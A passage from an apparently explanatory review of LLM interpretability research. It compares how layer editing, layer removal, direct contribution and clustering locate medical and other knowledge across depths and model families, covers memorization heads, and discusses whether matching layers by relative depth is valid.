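| Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B | Editing success | 4–8 of 28 | 15–30 |
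| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation times gradient | Attention, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way up | 0–67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and UltraMedical | Direct contribution to the answer | 17–31 of 32 | 55–100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Four methods, drugs | 15–45 of 80 | 19–57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Four methods, symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 of 80 | 0–11 and 19–51 |
| Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B | Four methods | Mostly the second half | 50–100 |

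Three of these rows concern Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement.

### Three measures of the same fact

The results can all be correct, because editing success, removal damage and direct contribution are different quantities. Suppose a question asks what kind of drug warfarin is, and option B is "anticoagulant". Layer 5 adds 1 unit of "anticoagulant" to the residual stream. Layer 30 finds the matching option and adds 5 units to the score of its letter. The output matrix scores only the letters, so layer 5 makes no direct contribution to the answer.

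| Measure | Layer 5 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the score of B | 0 | 5 |
| Fall in the score of B when the layer is removed | 5 | 5 |
| Effect of editing the layer to correct a wrong fact | Works in any order of options | Works only while the right option is B |

The answer depends entirely on layer 5, even though layer 5 contributes nothing to it directly. This is why Keng and Sun find their signal in the upper half of the model. A component scores well in their test if it pushes the output toward the right letter, and early layers mostly prepare information for later ones. They point out that their method doesn't capture a component's influence on later components.

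Removing layer 5 does as much damage as removing layer 30, so a removal test can't show which layer supplies the fact and which turns it into an answer. Layer 5 is the better one to edit, because every later layer can use the corrected fact. An edit to layer 30 that only raises option B's score fails when the options change order.

Clustering shows that information is present at a layer, but not that the layer put it there or that the model uses it. Two drugs can have similar vectors at a layer that no answer depends on, and those vectors stay similar through later layers unless something changes them.

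The only direct way to tell which layers can be trimmed from a model is to remove them and measure the damage, and this tests only the model as it stands. It would be a mistake to keep layers 4 to 8 because they are easy to edit, or to discard the lower half because it contributes little directly to the answer letters.

### Differences between model families

The depth of the influential neurons that Onami and colleagues identified depends more on the model than on the field, and models from the same family tend to be alike. Gemma 4 E4B resembles the larger Gemma 3 12B, and in both Qwen3 8B and 14B these neurons are spread across all layers. But OLMo 3 7B resembles Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different family.

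In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied a narrower ability, memorization, in a larger set of 20 models from six families whose training data are public. They counted a text as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens from its training data, reproduced the next 32 exactly. To score an attention head, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in that layer and measured how much of the memorized text changed.

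Chen, Han and Miyao then averaged the scores in each layer, adjusted for the number of layers, and compared the profiles. Profiles within a family were very similar, with an average similarity close to 0.9 among the Pythia models. The three generations of OLMo also resembled one another. Similarity between other families was lower, and StarCoder, which trained only on code, differed most from the rest. They attribute these differences to the training recipe, meaning the model design, data and training method together, but their comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

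In every model the study scored with about 7 billion parameters or more, some heads mattered more for some kinds of text than for others, so this general pattern can carry over between models even if the depths do not. Chen, Han and Miyao took the 20 percent of heads that mattered most for each domain of training text. In these models, the sets of heads overlapped on average by 66 to 97 percent between examples from the same domain, but by only 14 to 24 percent between domains. Random sets would overlap by about 11 percent. However, the domains include code, which differs from prose in format as well as subject, and the study tested reciting passages rather than answering questions about them.

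Model families also differ in how well they tolerate layer removal. In Marinescu and colleagues' test, removing single layers severely damaged the answers of Gemma 3 and MedGemma, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B were the most robust. The number of layers a developer can safely remove may therefore not carry over between families either.

### Whether relative depth is a fair comparison

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often align them by relative depth. Layer 16 of a 32-layer model then corresponds roughly to layer 32 of a 64-layer model. This assumes that each stage of computation takes up the same fraction of the layers in both models.

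The similarity within the Pythia family suggests that matching layers by relative depth is a reasonable approximation for models that share a design and training data. The mathematics results show that it can fail badly across families. Llama's critical layers, 15 and 18, are at relative depths of 48 and 58 percent. The matching layers in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, would be 13 and 16, but Qwen depends on layer 23, at 85 percent.

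A developer who applied Llama's layer ranking to Qwen would protect the wrong layers. If they then removed a quarter of the model by taking out the deepest layers except the last, they would remove layers 20 to 26. Removing layer 23 alone eliminates most of the model's ability on these mathematics tests.

Relative depth also seems wrong for the first layers of a model. In both Qwen and Llama, the layers needed to produce coherent text were the first one or two. If larger models also need about two, these layers make up 6 percent of a 32-layer model but less than 3 percent of an 80-layer one. It may be better to count the first few layers from the bottom and the last few from the top, and to use relative depth only for those in between.

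Another option is to match layers by what they compute. CKA, the activation score that compares how similar tokens are to one another, also works between models with vectors of different lengths. A tester could run both models on the same medical texts and pair the layers with the highest CKA. Removal tests on both models would then show whether paired layers are equally important, since a high CKA shows only that they represent the texts similarly.

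### Sizes and architectures tested

| What the study compared | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer removal before and after further training | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | 7–8 billion |
| Direct contributions before and after medical fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| Active neurons before and after medical fine-tuning | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Phi-3.5 | Under 4 to 8 billion |
| Editing at different depths | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 | 3–8 billion |
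| Maps of medical knowledge | Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, MedGemma, Qwen, GPT-OSS | 27–120 billion |
| Depth of influential neurons | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and 4, GPT-OSS, OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 | 4–20 billion |
| Depth of heads used for memorized text | Pythia, OLMo 1–3, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder | 160 million to 32 billion |

The evidence that critical layers stay critical after further training comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters, apart from the comparison of Gemma with MedGemma. Larger models may behave differently. For example, the contrast between necessary and plastic layers fades at 32 and 70 billion parameters.

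All of these models are transformers, and nearly all are dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights of each layer. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Removing a layer removes all its experts, so medical and legal text could depend on different experts in a layer that gets the same score for both. For such models, removing individual experts would be more informative than using a layer ranking from a dense model.
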